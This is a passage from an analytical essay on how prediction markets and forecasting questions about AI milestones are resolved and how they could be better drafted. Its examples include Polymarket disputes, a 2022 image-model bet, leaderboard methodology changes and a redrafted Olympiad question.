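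According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, UMA token holders vote on a disputed question after one or two days of public debate. The winner of a dispute gets back their bond, usually $750, plus half of the loser's, a gain of $375. Based on the bonds alone, objecting is worthwhile only for someone with at least a two-thirds chance of winning, but the bond matters little to a trader with $50,000 riding on the outcome.

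The voters can also split the payout, though this is rare. Each contract then pays 50 cents instead of refunding what the holder paid. Someone who paid 10 cents for YES makes 40 cents, and someone who paid 90 cents for NO loses 40. Holders of the cheaper contract therefore have a reason to argue that nobody can tell what happened.

Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an independent collection of past rulings, says that Polymarket's voters consider the "spirit" of a market as well as the literal wording of its rules. The spirit is how a reasonable participant would have understood the market at the start. In the guide's example, a hot dog would not count in a market on whether somebody ate a sandwich, even though some definitions of a sandwich include hot dogs. The guide also describes inconsistent results. The rules for a motor race in Detroit and for New York's Democratic mayoral primary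 both allowed resolution by a consensus of credible reports. Voters insisted on official results for the race, but the primary market resolved on press reports without an objection.

Polymarket sometimes used to refund traders when a vote went against what it had intended. It now relies more on clarifications, which token holders usually treat as authoritative, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*. Under the company's policy, a clarification cannot change a question's fundamental intent, but traders often argue about whether a particular clarification does so.

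In June 2026, a dispute arose over a Polymarket contract on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. The company sold 32 bitcoin in the last days of May but disclosed the sale on June 1, after the deadline, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Somebody twice proposed resolving the contract as NO, and others objected both times. The main complaint, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, was that the rules had changed after people had traded millions of dollars. The same problem could easily arise with an AI milestone if a company finished a system in December and announced it in January.

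Critics of the voting system have argued that large token holders can influence markets in which they have money, as Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports. Polymarket's answer, quoted in Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, is that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. This is less reassuring for AI milestones that arrive in an unexpected form than for ordinary contracts, such as those on football matches, because the unexpected cases are the most likely to reach a vote.

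### The image bet of 2022

One bet shows how much is left to judgment even when the rules are short and the judges have nothing to gain. In June 2022 OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. It could draw the right objects but often arranged them wrongly. The blogger Scott Alexander expected this problem to disappear within months. A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought the program needed an internal model of the world, and that a real solution might be as hard as building human-level AI.

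They bet $100, on terms given by Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, they would take the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander, and ask it for:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- a man in a factory, in oils, looking at a cat in a top hat;
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art;
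- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D image;
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, in pixel art.

The model would draw ten pictures for each of the five prompts. It would pass a prompt if at least one picture was correct "in every particular", and Alexander would win if the model passed three prompts. If the two men disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

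Allowing ten attempts per prompt makes the test easier than it sounds. A model that draws a prompt correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts. If all five prompts are equally hard and the attempts are independent, it has a 77% chance of passing at least three and winning the bet.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won. Google's Imagen had drawn the five scenes, and he thought it had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Some image models refused to draw people, and by his account he and Vitor had agreed that robots could stand in for humans. Readers objected that the pictures were wrong in places. The argument grew until Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked his staff to grade the pictures.

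The judges passed only the picture of the cat. They thought the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. They also thought the robot did not look much like a farmer, or its surroundings much like a cathedral. Substituting a robot for a human farmer had made the picture harder to judge, because people have a much vaguer idea of what a robot farmer looks like. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait the full three years.

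| Pictures | Alexander's count | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | 0 | |
| Imagen, September 2022 | 3 | 1 (Surge) |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | | 2 (Surge) |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | 3 | 4 (a forum post) |
| GPT-4o, June 2025 | 5 | Gwern agreed that Alexander had won |

The grading in January 2024 also settled a prediction contest's question on whether an AI would win the bet by the end of 2023. Traders had given a 62% chance that Chen would grant the win, and some were furious when he counted only two passes. In one picture, the fox wore lipstick, but the astronaut was not quite holding the fox.

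Nearly a year later, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Google's newer model with four out of five prompts, using only four pictures for each. Alexander, judging what were probably the same pictures, counted three because he could not see the lipstick. Three was still enough to win, but he could not reach Chen for confirmation, so he let the bet continue.

On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first attempt. Gwern accepted the result, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander announced his win in July.

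The judges disagreed by two prompts over the Imagen pictures, although they all used the same very strict wording, because it did not specify how orange a ball could be and still count as red. Alexander came to think that the early graders had been right, because the older models were getting some details correct by coincidence. If he had insisted on his claim in 2022 and won, the result would have counted as a success for a model that could not reliably do the task.

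Vitor could still say that the bet had missed his point. Alexander gave GPT-4o a much longer prompt, with a fox in lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key, and it still made mistakes. He compares this to a person who hears a complicated request once and forgets part of it. Alexander may be right, but five short prompts could not settle whether a model understands what it draws. They did provide decent evidence about the narrower claim that image models would soon place details correctly, such as a bell on a llama.

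### A leaderboard that changes

The site behind Chatbot Arena has changed its scoring several times while people were betting on it. One change began with a suspicion that voters preferred long, neatly formatted answers, whatever their content. The group that started the leaderboard described a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The usual method gives each model a strength, chosen to fit the votes as well as possible. Style control adds a second term:

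log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + g × (difference in style)

For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length, then rescaled. This treats answers of 500 and 520 words as nearly equal, but answers of 20 and 40 words as very different. The number g measures how much voters reward the feature. LMSYS estimated it at 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for headings, bold type or lists. Between two equally strong models, one with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of the votes.

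The correction left the overall leader in first place but moved other models many places. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS acknowledged that the method may correct too much. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, which is part of its quality.

The "best AI model" markets therefore have to specify which table counts. The August 2025 rules, copied on Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, used scores with style control off. By that December, a parallel market used scores with style control on, which Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes as the default setting. Its headline named the setting, a simple and rather good way to prevent disputes. The older kind of market still used a table that visitors had to select, so a trader who bought the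 contract of the company on top when the leaderboard opened might have been looking at the wrong ranking.

The site, by then renamed Arena, made more adjustments in 2026. On July 14 it added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. On July 30 it made a bigger change by introducing AutoEval, in which a model trained on millions of past human votes predicts which answer people would prefer. A new AI system can therefore get a score within an hour. Arena's *AutoEval scores* reports a correlation above 0.98 with rankings from human votes. AutoEval picks the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they are more than 10 points apart, but even human votes can't statistically distinguish models within five points of each other. The high overall correlation is therefore of little use to a trader when the top two models are three points apart.

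The rules for Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?*, which opened two weeks after AutoEval, cover both changes. They specify "Adjustments: None" and exclude any model marked AutoEval at the time of the check. The exclusion protects traders from a machine's mistakes, but an excellent model released the day before the check would probably not count.

If the leaderboard site closes for good, the August market resolves to "Other", which pays everyone who bet on an unlisted model, whatever the best model is. Polymarket says the company market for the end of 2026 would use another source instead, but its rules do not name one. The August rule is arbitrary but predictable. The end-of-year rule is more likely to produce a sensible answer, though whoever chooses the source will already know which company would win under each option.

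### Meta's special entry

Sometimes the leaderboard's method stays the same but a contestant does something nobody planned for. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that in April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its name included "Experimental", but many people mistook it for the model Meta had released to the public. The public version, which wrote more plainly and used far fewer emojis, ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

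In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators complained that Meta should have made clear that it had customised its entry to please human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened their policies. If the experimental entry had ranked first on the day a market was due to be resolved, a resolver who read the question literally would have paid the people who backed Meta, even though the public could not use the model. A resolver who went by the question's purpose would have had to decide how much tuning is too much, since every company tunes its models to please people.

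Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem was wider. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release, and that a few large companies received a disproportionate share of the voting data. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best gets a score that is partly luck. If 27 equally good variants each had a standard error of five points, the highest score would be about ten points too high on average. New votes would gradually remove the error, so it matters most when a market is settled from the table soon after a launch.

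The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the paper's figures. The paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, while LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives 40.9% and says the lower figure omits families such as Llama and Gemma. This correction affects the complaint about unequal treatment but not the arithmetic of choosing the best of 27.

### New tasks in METR's time horizon

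METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Early in 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of the measure with version 1.1, which has more tasks. A question such as "When will a model reach a time horizon of 16 hours?" may have been open when the version changed, with fine print that refers to METR's published figure without specifying a version.

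Costa compared seven models with results on both versions and found that the revision did not multiply every model's horizon by the same number. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.206, so models one doubling apart on the old version are about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. A resolver therefore can't use a single factor to convert old thresholds to the new scale.

Suppose that four hours means the same on both versions. The two doublings from four to 16 hours on the old version become 2.41 doublings on the new one, so a model that would have just reached 16 hours on the old tasks now scores about 21, and the question resolves YES earlier. If the old figures were doubling every six months, going from four to 16 hours would have taken a year. On the new version, the same rate of progress reaches 16 hours in about ten months, so a forecaster who predicted AI progress exactly would give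 a date two months too late.

Converting the threshold would not be much fairer. With only seven models, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, and the converted threshold anywhere from about 16 to 27 hours. The resolver could keep using version 1.0, but only while someone still tests new models on it. Using whatever METR currently publishes is the simplest policy and probably the one most forecasters expect, though the answer would then depend partly on which tasks METR chooses.

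People with money at stake do consider that a measure might stop being reported. On Manifold's market about a bet against fast AI progress, one of the two bettors wrote that they would very likely lose unless something odd happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks in the bet.

### The 2016 survey, scored afterwards

People can also judge forecasts years later, without a platform or a set procedure. AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the source of the Atari milestone, asked researchers when machines would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. A judge may therefore have to decide whether a laboratory could have done a task that none attempted.

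Some milestones were hard to judge even when someone had attempted the task. Before AI Impacts judged that the Atari milestone had probably been met, it had to consider whether the human baseline was as good as a professional game tester and whether 57 games could count as "all Atari games".

Patrick Levermore scored the whole set of milestone forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). By his count, the researchers had expected nine of the milestones to have happened by then, and ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. He concluded that they had done fairly well, but warned that some of his judgments were subjective and that he could count only public results.

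Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the researchers' margin over that baseline was 0.04. With 32 milestones, a single disputed call can matter a good deal. If the researchers gave a task a 10% chance and the judge changes the verdict from "done" to "not done", the penalty for that task falls from 0.81 to 0.01 and the average falls by 0.025. Two changes of that size in the other direction would eliminate the margin. But if they gave the task a 50% chance, the penalty is 0.25 whichever way the judge rules. A list of unclear cases is therefore of little use without their forecast probabilities. The count of ten against nine is even less reliable, because a judge could be wrong about several tasks in each direction and still get ten.

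### Literal reading or evident purpose

People who favour strict literalism want forecasters to be able to work out the ruling in advance. A question's purpose is usually not written down, and the people arguing about it after the event already know which interpretation would pay them. Following the exact wording also gives a biased judge less discretion. This matters most where judges may own contracts on the question they are judging, as critics say of Polymarket's voters, and least in a bet like Alexander's, whose named judge had no stake.

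Literal readings are easier to exploit than their defenders tend to admit, though. Meta's special entry was an attempt to do well on the measure as it stood. Polymarket traders use the term "dispute hunting" for objecting to an obviously correct result because the named source has not yet published it in the required form. Literal readings are also only as predictable as the wording allows. "Correct in every particular" was a literal standard, yet it produced scores of three and one for the same pictures.

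The argument for resolving a question by its purpose is that this better informs readers, most of whom see only the headline and the probability beside it. In the Olympiad example, the headline asks whether an AI will reach the gold standard, and the probability of that is 50%. If the question is resolved literally, the published probability becomes 30%, which is wrong for nearly everyone who reads it.

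Ruling by a question's purpose makes forecasts more informative only if forecasters expect such a ruling when they make them. If they expected a literal reading and published 30%, a generous ruling afterwards cannot make that forecast more informative. It only moves money or points from people who read the rules to people who did not. By then, readers who want to know what AI can do have little need for the ruling. Questions about o3 and the 85% mark resolved in different ways, but anyone could still look up the score. On Polymarket's Olympiad contract, YES was trading at about 20 cents after two perfect scores, which suggests that traders do not count on a generous ruling.

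Resolvers should therefore follow the text of a question where it is clear, even if the result is silly, and use the question's purpose to choose between readings where it is not. A resolver who sees a silly result coming should clarify the rules early, before anyone knows whom the change will benefit. If neither the text nor the purpose gives an answer, annulling the question is fairer than guessing, and much fairer than paying each side half. Metaculus already does something close to this. The approach also fits the two rulings on the basketball. In 2022, an orange ball did not count as red. In 2025, Gwern was considering a picture with a yellow tint, and the prompt alone did not determine what "red" should look like in it.

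## Writing questions that keep their meaning

A question's author can settle doubtful cases while drafting, before anybody has points or money riding on them. The best-known check on a draft is the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* names after Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if somebody who knows every future fact but cannot read the author's mind could settle it. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that struggles. The clairvoyant could watch everything the AI ever did and still not know what the author would count as a goal.

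### Passing the test and missing the target

The test catches vagueness, but a clear question can still be about the wrong thing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, which it runs along with 60 superforecasters. One question was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. The institute defined the otherwise vague "substantially assist" as requiring five mathematicians in the field to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". "Solved" meant that the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognised the solution.

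A forecasting question can be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer and still fail to measure the milestone it names. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. He read the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, which require a two-year wait after publication, and put the chance at 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. OpenAI's agents then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but the 2027 question will almost certainly still resolve NO because the two years cannot be up in time. Mayland forecast the criterion very well, but anyone who took his 2% as the chance of AI solving such a problem by then would have been badly misled.

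Mayland also does a "pre-mortem", in which he imagines that his forecast has failed and works out why. A question writer can do the same with a draft, by imagining that it resolved YES and the writer learned nothing about AI, or that it resolved NO in the same week that AI did what the writer had in mind, and working out how each could happen. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common failures of technical questions. This exercise is a decent way to find them, but only the ones the writer can imagine.

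### The target in a sentence

In January 2026 the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated about a 20% chance that, by the end of the year, AI would be able to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and she thought AI had reached the milestone. Readers objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she calls the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

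One more sentence in January, stating that the mathematics mattered and not the prose, would have settled this. Such a sentence takes little effort to write, but forecasters may treat it as a second criterion and appeal to it whenever the first goes against them. The fine print should therefore limit it to cases where the other rules are unclear.

Under Metaculus's checklist for approving questions, a question's headline should make neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than its resolution criteria, and the author should remove any complicating detail that does not make the question more insightful.

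### Tools, attempts, money and human help

AI Digest's annual surveys have some of the most careful wording on what an AI system may use. The 2026 question on the hardest part of FrontierMath, copied in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, allows any tools and scaffolding that give the AI "no unfair and systematic advantage" over the human comparison group. Like the survey's SWE-bench question, it therefore rules out unequal internet access and letting the grader pick the best of several answers.

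This standard can lead to different rulings on different tests. For the 2025 survey, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, did not count o3's 71.7% score on SWE-bench Verified. They understood it to be the best of five attempts, and a programmer repairing real software cannot see the hidden tests that would identify the best one. Yet on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, they accepted a Claude score based on the best of 128 half-hour attempts, because the run cost less than paying people and the human results also included a best-of-eight score. A question writer who copies a rule about attempts from one benchmark to another may therefore choose the wrong rule.

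The surveys also cap spending at what it would cost to pay people to do equally well. The 2026 version explains how to calculate this cap. In an invented example, a test has five problems that people would charge $100, $200, $400, $1,000 and $5,000 to solve, and an AI solves three of them.

1. Add up the three cheapest problems, whichever three the AI solved: $700.
2. For each of the two it failed, add the dearest of those three: 2 × $400 = $800.
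3. The AI may spend up to $1,500 on the whole test.

Under this rule, neither of o3's well-known runs on ARC-AGI would have counted, because even the cheaper one cost about five times as much as paying people. Excluding such runs suits a question about when AI becomes worth paying for, but would defeat the purpose of a question meant to give early warning. The rule is also hard to apply, because the resolver has to estimate what it would cost to have people solve problems that hardly anyone can solve. Manifold's copy of the survey's question about an index combining 37 benchmarks applies the attempts rule to each benchmark separately, and it seems very unlikely that anyone will check all 37.

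At the other extreme, the whole rule in Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* is "pass@1 no-holds barred other than training on the test set". The AI gets one answer per problem and can otherwise use any method. The rule is short enough that people will actually read it. Taken literally, it lets a system look up leaked answers during the test, provided it never trained on them, but a few extra words would rule that out.

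Cotra's prediction about playing Pokémon limited human help by comparison with an existing set-up. It allowed only general-purpose scaffolding that "doesn't do any more hand-holding than the Claude Plays Pokemon scaffold", which her readers could look at. A known example is often easier to apply than a definition of "hand-holding". However, somebody has to preserve the example, because the project may change its software before the question resolves.

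### Fresh problems and fixed versions

Requiring new or private test items protects a question against contamination. Cotra chose the game Slay the Spire 2 for another prediction partly because a model could have memorised far more about the first game. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, and private test sets under strict access controls.

Fresh sets tend to be small, however. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test that keeps replacing its problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, solving five of the section's 15 problems. The forecasts for 2026 and 2030 therefore differed by only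 about three problems, and a score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

Later sets may be harder, but the institute says the answer can no longer fall below 33%. If a question uses the best score from a long series of small sets, an easy set or a lucky run will eventually decide the answer. An author could instead ask for the average over four consecutive sets. With 60 problems, the standard error would be about six percentage points, but the answer would take longer to arrive.

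Specifying a test's version is meant to keep the test from changing between the forecast and the result. The 2025 survey tied its question on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to the 40 tasks in the original paper. Its OSWorld question did not specify a version, and an update in July changed most of the tasks, so the scores at the start and end of the year are hard to compare. But specifying a version helps only if somebody still runs it. The RE-Bench question specified the "original 7" tasks, but Epoch AI reports that the final score of 1.13 came from a run on five.

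For FrontierMath's hardest tier, the 2026 survey takes the opposite approach and counts any update Epoch AI publishes that is of "comparable difficulty". Someone will have to judge what is comparable, and the data to do this properly seldom exist. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale between METR's two versions would take about 31 models tested on both, but only seven were.

For a question that lasts a year, fixing the benchmark version is usually better. Over five or ten years it probably isn't, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. A question that long needs a rule for choosing the successor, or a target that does not depend on one benchmark.

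### Fallback sources and automated questions

The best measurements of how often forecasting questions go wrong come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Starting from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, AI agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it, and kept only those with top marks on all three. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro later resolved them, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 where the copies disagreed.

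An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 by hand. Three of these needed annulment. The automated resolver had made four errors: two wrong answers and two failures to annul. From this Bosse and colleagues estimate:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need annulling | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Resolutions that are wrong | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The historical annulment rate at Metaculus is estimated at about 8%, which is inside the first interval, so the system may be no better than people. The system also had an easier task. Its questions ran for less than three months, while a question about an AI milestone in 2031 leaves far more time for developments its wording did not anticipate. Its questions were mostly on matters such as regulation, court cases and hurricanes, and none of the 12 topic groups was about AI.

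The three annulled questions all lacked a usable source. A US government shutdown had stopped the data for one, and the permitted sources for the other two did not publish the required figure. A fallback source is an easy safeguard against this, and an older Metaculus *Question template* had one line for a primary source and another for a secondary one. The two sources may disagree, so the fine print should state that the second counts only if the first has published nothing by a certain date.

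Sources also change after the deadline. One automated question was whether a US government department would list certain grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. Gemini checked the page as it stood in January, found a plausible "last updated" date and resolved the question. Opus, with some prompting, found archived copies from the right weeks. Leaderboard questions could require an archived copy made at the deadline.

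None of the automated checks compared a question with a stated target, and the clairvoyance test does not either. A system that is excellent at removing ambiguity could still produce thousands of trivial questions. When expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions, they rejected 8% as flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

### Hard cases, judges and annulment

Some cases are predictable enough to decide beforehand. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), which concerns the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, specifies which column to read and when. It also breaks ties in favour of the model that reached the score first, and counts the successor if a company merges. A merger clause like this would have helped the 2025 survey, which asked about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI before xAI bought the social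 network X. The organisers then had to plan to estimate how much of the merged company's revenue came from AI.

Two or three invented cases, each with a ruling, help readers see how the judge is likely to reason. A new case can still fall between the examples, as the dispute over AlphaTensor and the four-colour theorem showed.

Someone still has to decide cases that a question's text leaves open. In the 2026 survey, Eli Lifland "is responsible for final judgment on resolution decisions," though the rules limit his discretion in places. For example, he may count a model released in 2026 but tested later only if the delay gave it no unfair advantage, such as scaffolding that did not exist in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland kept his name off the 2025 leaderboard because he was making the rulings. This removed a reason to favour his own forecasts, if not every possible bias.

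Metaculus does not let authors appoint a judge. Its checklist also warns against questions that depend on a person saying particular words, such as when a losing candidate will concede. People under pressure hedge, and Austin Chen's gold-medal market took that risk by depending on Christiano or Yudkowsky to acknowledge the result, though this seems to have caused no problem. A panel avoids dependence on one person. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions around a "resolution council", but adds that the council has to be willing to do the work.

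An annulment clause should cover cases where an assumption behind the question fails. The 2025 survey had four questions on the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that defined those levels, dropping persuasion and changing how it tracked chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the questions on persuasion and on these weapons risks would both resolve as ambiguous. In the end, only the persuasion question did. The weapons question resolved YES, against a median forecast of 30%, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the old definition. That may well be the right answer, but forecasters had spent months with reason to think the question would be annulled. The question could have avoided this confusion with a clause such as "If OpenAI replaces the framework, apply the 2023 definitions, and annul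 if they can no longer be applied."

Clauses like these belong in the question before it opens. Metaculus strongly discourages later changes because people have already forecast on the old wording, and it normally records any changes in the question's text and comments.

### Questions that differ in one condition

Metaculus suggests writing several questions when one cannot capture the target. An author who wants to know whether the United States will decline as a world power can instead ask whether it will lose first place in GDP, whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. For an AI milestone, it is more useful to write nearly identical questions that change one condition at a time, so that the pattern of answers shows how the milestone was reached.

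Take a basic question on whether an AI will reach the gold-medal score at the Olympiad within the students' time limits.

| Change to the basic question | Answers that would reveal the route | What they would show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the time limit | Basic NO, changed YES | AI could do it, but only with longer to work |
| Require a model already open to the public | Basic YES, changed NO | Only unreleased systems could do it |
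| Require formal proofs | Basic YES, changed NO | The successful proofs were in ordinary language |
| Require a full solution to the hardest problem | Basic YES, changed NO | The easier problems were enough |

The forecasts are informative even before the questions resolve. If forecasters give the basic question 30% and the version without a time limit 45%, they see a 15% chance that AI will reach the milestone only by exceeding the limit. The version without the limit can't be less likely than the basic one, so if its forecast is lower, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

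Comparing forecasts doesn't reveal the effect of one condition when the questions differ in several ways at once. For 2030, the median expert on the panel gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently", which is much harder, but its 17 forecasters gave 26.5% for the years before 2030. One question also required Clay's recognition and the other required journal publication, and different people answered them, so these two numbers can't show what forecasters thought about independence.

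The main drawback of adding variants of a question is that each extra one gets fewer forecasters. Making four changes one at a time gives five questions, including the original, while using every combination would give 16. The variants also have to be far enough apart. Cotra set an easier and a harder target for AI video, a coherent four-minute story and a festival-quality film of more than ten minutes, and decided in retrospect that they were too close together. It is better to copy the rules into each question than to save space by referring to another question's rules, which Metaculus advises against because readers then skip them.

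Linked questions may also improve the forecasts. For 500 of their questions, Bosse and colleagues had agents write and forecast three to five smaller questions before answering the main one. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is small, and some of it may have come from doing the research for the smaller questions two days later.

Another method is to ask how likely a distant outcome is if a nearer one happens. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with trees of these conditional questions between 2022 and 2023, partly to find out which questions would be most useful to answer. For broad scenarios of AI progress, the institute has also asked panel members to predict what share of a vote each scenario would receive. That can be a sensible way to handle a target with no clear criterion, but the number is easy to misread. A forecaster who is certain that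 a scenario will win with 60% of the vote answers 60%, even though they give it a 100% chance of winning. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute's own report had presented the shares as probabilities, and that the institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out.

### The gold-medal question, redrafted

The question "Will an AI win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad?" leaves many details unspecified. Suppose someone wrote it in January 2025 about that July's contest.

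| Part | New wording | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Will an AI reach the gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the students' time limits? | Only students can receive a medal |
| Target | The aim is to learn whether AI can reliably solve new competition problems with complete proofs. Use this sentence only where the rules below are unclear. | What a resolver should go by in a doubtful case |
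| Score | One AI system's solutions to the six problems must score at least as much as the lowest-scoring student gold medallist. | The gold threshold changes every year |
| Format | Proofs may be in ordinary language or a formal language such as Lean. People may translate the problems but may not add answers. | Whether English counts, and what a translator may do |
| System | The developer must fix the system before the first exam. It may be closed and may combine several models. | Training on the solutions; open-source rules |
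| Help | The system gets four and a half hours for each day's three problems, with any amount of computing power. It may run code but may not use the internet. No person may help it or choose among its solutions, and it submits one solution per problem. | Tools, attempts, cost and human selection |
| Judges | The Olympiad's graders mark the solutions. If they decline, three former medallists with no ties to the developer do so. | Companies that grade themselves |
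| Evidence | The result must be public by August 31, 2025. The site's staff accept the developer's account of the conditions unless they find evidence against it. | Late announcements and private runs |
| Annulment | Annul the question if the 2025 Olympiad does not take place. Otherwise, if nothing qualifies, resolve NO. | Cancellation, and years in which nobody tries |
| Hard cases | Gold after two days of computing is a NO. The prompt may contain general advice on Olympiad problems. | Slow systems and coached ones |

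Four invented outcomes show the difference. The old wording has two columns because a resolver could read it strictly, in which case no AI can ever win a medal, or loosely, in which case any gold-level score counts.

| Outcome | Target reached? | Old, strict | Old, loose | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model writes five proofs in English on time, and the Olympiad's graders give it a gold-level score | Yes | NO | YES | YES |
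| A model writes thousands of solutions, and its developer's mathematicians choose which to submit | No | NO | YES | NO |
| A company trains a model in October, after the solutions have spread online, and reports a perfect score | Not shown | NO | YES | NO |
| A model solves all six problems but needs five hours on the second day | Yes, in substance | NO | YES | NO |

Under either reading, the old question resolves the same way in all four cases, so its resolution could not distinguish a real success from a dubious one. The new wording separates them in the first three cases but fails in the last, where the answer depends on a difference of half an hour. A five-hour limit would have the same problem with a system that took five hours and ten minutes. The linked version with no time limit is better because it would resolve YES and show what had happened.

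The redraft benefits from hindsight. It provides for closed models and proofs in English because those caused trouble in 2025. Someone writing in January 2025 might have included a careful paragraph on Lean without considering who chooses among the solutions.

### What better drafting could change

Take the earlier example of a target with a 0.30 chance of arriving, and suppose better drafting raises the chance of a YES with the target from 0.80 to 0.95 and cuts the chance without it from 0.20 to 0.05. Then

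P(YES) = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.285 + 0.035 = 0.32

| | First draft | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| P(YES) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Target has arrived, given YES | 63% | 89% |
| Target has arrived, given NO | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that the answer and the target disagree | 20% | 5% |

These numbers are all illustrative, and no set of clauses guarantees them. In this example, redrafting the question moves the forecast by only six points but makes the answer much better evidence about the target. Before the question resolves, someone who gives the target a 30% chance expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 on it. Learning the answer to the first draft would reduce that expected penalty to about 0.14, and learning the answer to the redraft would reduce it to about 0.05.

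### The case against long fine print

The redrafted question has more than 230 words of rules, and many people will not read them. Traders on the o3 question bought before reading rules that were much shorter. If most forecasters go by the headline, the extra clauses mainly transfer money or points to the few who read them. As Mayland warns, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The condition most likely to change the answer therefore belongs in the headline, where the redraft above puts the time limit.

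Each condition is also another way for the question to resolve NO after the target has arrived. If there are eight conditions and a real success has an independent 97% chance of meeting each one, it meets all eight only 78% of the time, slightly worse than the first draft's 80%. To reach 95%, each condition would have to hold in about 99.4% of real successes.

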